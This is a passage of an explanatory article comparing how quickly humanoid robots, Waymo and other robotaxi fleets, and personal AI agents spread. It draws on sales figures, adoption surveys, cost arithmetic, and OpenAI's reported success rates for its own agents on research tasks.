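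Factories that do buy humanoids tend to buy them in bulk. Jack Technology, a maker of sewing equipment, has ordered 2,000, according to 潮新闻. China's industry ministry wants the capacity to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026. If such orders become normal, humanoid sales will rise and fall with a few large customers and programmes, as sales of robot arms have.

### Robotaxis, one city at a time

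Robotaxis already do the job their customers pay for, so their figures avoid the main problem with the humanoid figures. A rider buys one trip, and an operator can add one car at a time, but opening a new city is a project. Waymo's staff first drive the streets to build detailed maps. The company then needs depots where it can charge, clean and repair the cars, and staff who advise the cars remotely.

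Robotaxi permits differ from place to place. In California, Waymo needs approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run cars without a driver and from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. In August 2025, New York City let Waymo begin testing with up to eight cars, each with a person in the driver's seat.

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020 and to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Los Angeles followed that November, Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and Miami in January 2026, so the gaps between cities are getting shorter. In February 2026 Waymo reported over 400,000 paid rides a week in six metropolitan areas and said it was preparing for more than 20 other cities.

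| Date | Waymo's paid rides a week | Cars | Rides per car per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 100,000 | about 700 | 20 |
| Spring 2025 | 250,000 | about 1,500 | 24 |
| December 2025 | 450,000 | about 3,100 | 21 |

The last row combines a letter from the investor Tiger Global, reported by CNBC, with the number of cars in a Waymo safety recall. Waymo's fleet doubled about every seven and a half months, almost the same pace as humanoid shipments in 2026. Each car kept doing 20 or more trips a day, so the work done grew roughly in line with the number of cars, which nobody can yet show for humanoids.

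Once Waymo was allowed to operate in a city, it spread quickly there. The data firm YipitData estimated Waymo had 27% of ride-hailing spending in its San Francisco service area in April 2025, 20 months after California let it charge for driverless rides at all hours. Its share of the whole ride-hailing market is tiny. Waymo and Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese company Baidu, together provided about 700,000 rides a week in late 2025, roughly one for every 380 trips that Uber arranged. Baidu said Apollo Go reached 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, when it covered 22 cities. Another Chinese operator, Pony.ai, ended 2025 with about 1,160 cars.

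The formula for a robot's installed cost also applies to a robotaxi fleet in a city. Suppose that maps, permits and depots cost $50 million and each car costs $150,000. With 100 cars, the operator spends $650,000 per car, and halving the price of a car would save 11.5%. With 1,000 cars, it spends $200,000 per car, and the same price cut would save 37.5%. Cheaper cars would therefore do more to expand fleets in cities that are already open than to open new ones. Small towns might wait a long time for service, because a fleet of 20 cars could not repay the cost of opening.

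A solar farm keeps working if one panel fails, but one accident can stop a robotaxi fleet in which every car runs the same software under the same permit. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

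### AI agents: accounts, use and work

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with the company's personal agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA. That is about 3% of the two countries' adults. Meta didn't have to build or ship a device for each user, and it could advertise to the more than 250 million people there who already used Facebook. OpenAI didn't open its own personal agents, called Dots, to $20-a-month subscribers until 2 December, so they haven't been available long enough to compare.

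Someone may open an account out of curiosity and never come back, or never trust the agent with an email or a purchase. American surveys of AI in general show a similar gap, with most adults using it but only a quarter of those users doing so every day.

Official surveys of firms show a slower spread. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 8% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, that pace would take AI from 1% to 50% of firms in about 8.7 years, close to the figure for home computers. In the United States, the Census Bureau's figure rose from 5.4% in February 2024 to about 18% by the end of 2025, but the Bureau broadened its question during that period, so part of the rise comes from the change in wording.

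These surveys cover any use of AI, including older tools. In McKinsey's November 2025 survey, 23% of companies were expanding their use of AI agents somewhere in the business, but no more than 10% were doing so in any one function, such as marketing or IT. McKinsey sells advice on AI, and its respondents are probably more enthusiastic about it than average.

OpenAI has published some of the best evidence on the work AI agents do, though it comes from agents used by its own staff. In November 2026 it reported that its agents had completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

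When an AI agent's success rate rises, the time it saves can rise by a larger percentage. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and setting up the agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes. If failed attempts are worthless, the average time saved is 180 minutes times the success rate, minus 20 minutes.

| Success rate | Minutes saved per task | Share of the task |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 21 | 12% |
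| 25% | 25 | 14% |
| 46% | 63 | 35% |
| 79% | 122 | 68% |

Doubling the success rate from 23% to 46% triples the time saved. If checking took an hour instead of 20 minutes, using the agent would add time at a 23% success rate and save only 23 minutes at 46%. Agents could therefore seem useless in a job for years and then spread through it quickly, even if their price stayed the same.

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 21 working days that is about $50,000 a month, or 2,500 times the price of a $20 subscription. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, and few other employers have staff whose work suits agents so well. Even so, the number of users is a poor measure of how much AI they use.

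### How much unit size explains

| Product | Smallest unit | Recent pace | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal AI agent | account, or about $20 a month | none to 10 million in six weeks | accounts |
| AI in EU firms | about $20 a month per user | 8% to 20% of firms in two years | any use |
| Humanoid | about $30,000 on average | doubling in eight months | shipments |
| Waymo robotaxi | a car costing over $100,000 | doubling in seven and a half months | cars in service |

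Software accounts spread far faster than machines, which is consistent with the claim that small units spread faster. But an agent runs on a phone its user already owns and can use data centres that companies have already built, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from a low price and how much from having nothing to manufacture. Unit price doesn't explain the growth of the two mach ​ines, since a robotaxi costs several times as much as the average humanoid and the robotaxi fleet grew about as fast.

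A fairer test holds the price fixed. An AI subscription costs small and large firms the same per user, yet Eurostat found that 17% of EU firms with 10 to 49 employees used AI in 2025, compared with 55% of those with 250 or more. Part of this gap exists because a large firm counts as a user if any part of it uses AI. If each employee independently had a 2% chance of starting to use AI at work, a firm of 20 would have a 33% chance of having at least one user, and a firm of 500 would almost certainly have one. The rest of the gap probably exists because large firms have more tasks to try AI on and more specialists to set it up.

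The $20 subscription price helps explain how so many people could try an agent within weeks. But OpenAI's median researcher uses as much AI in a day as that subscription would cover in ten years, which the price doesn't explain. Such heavy use depends on how often the agent succeeds and how long its work takes to check, and both vary from job to job at the same price.
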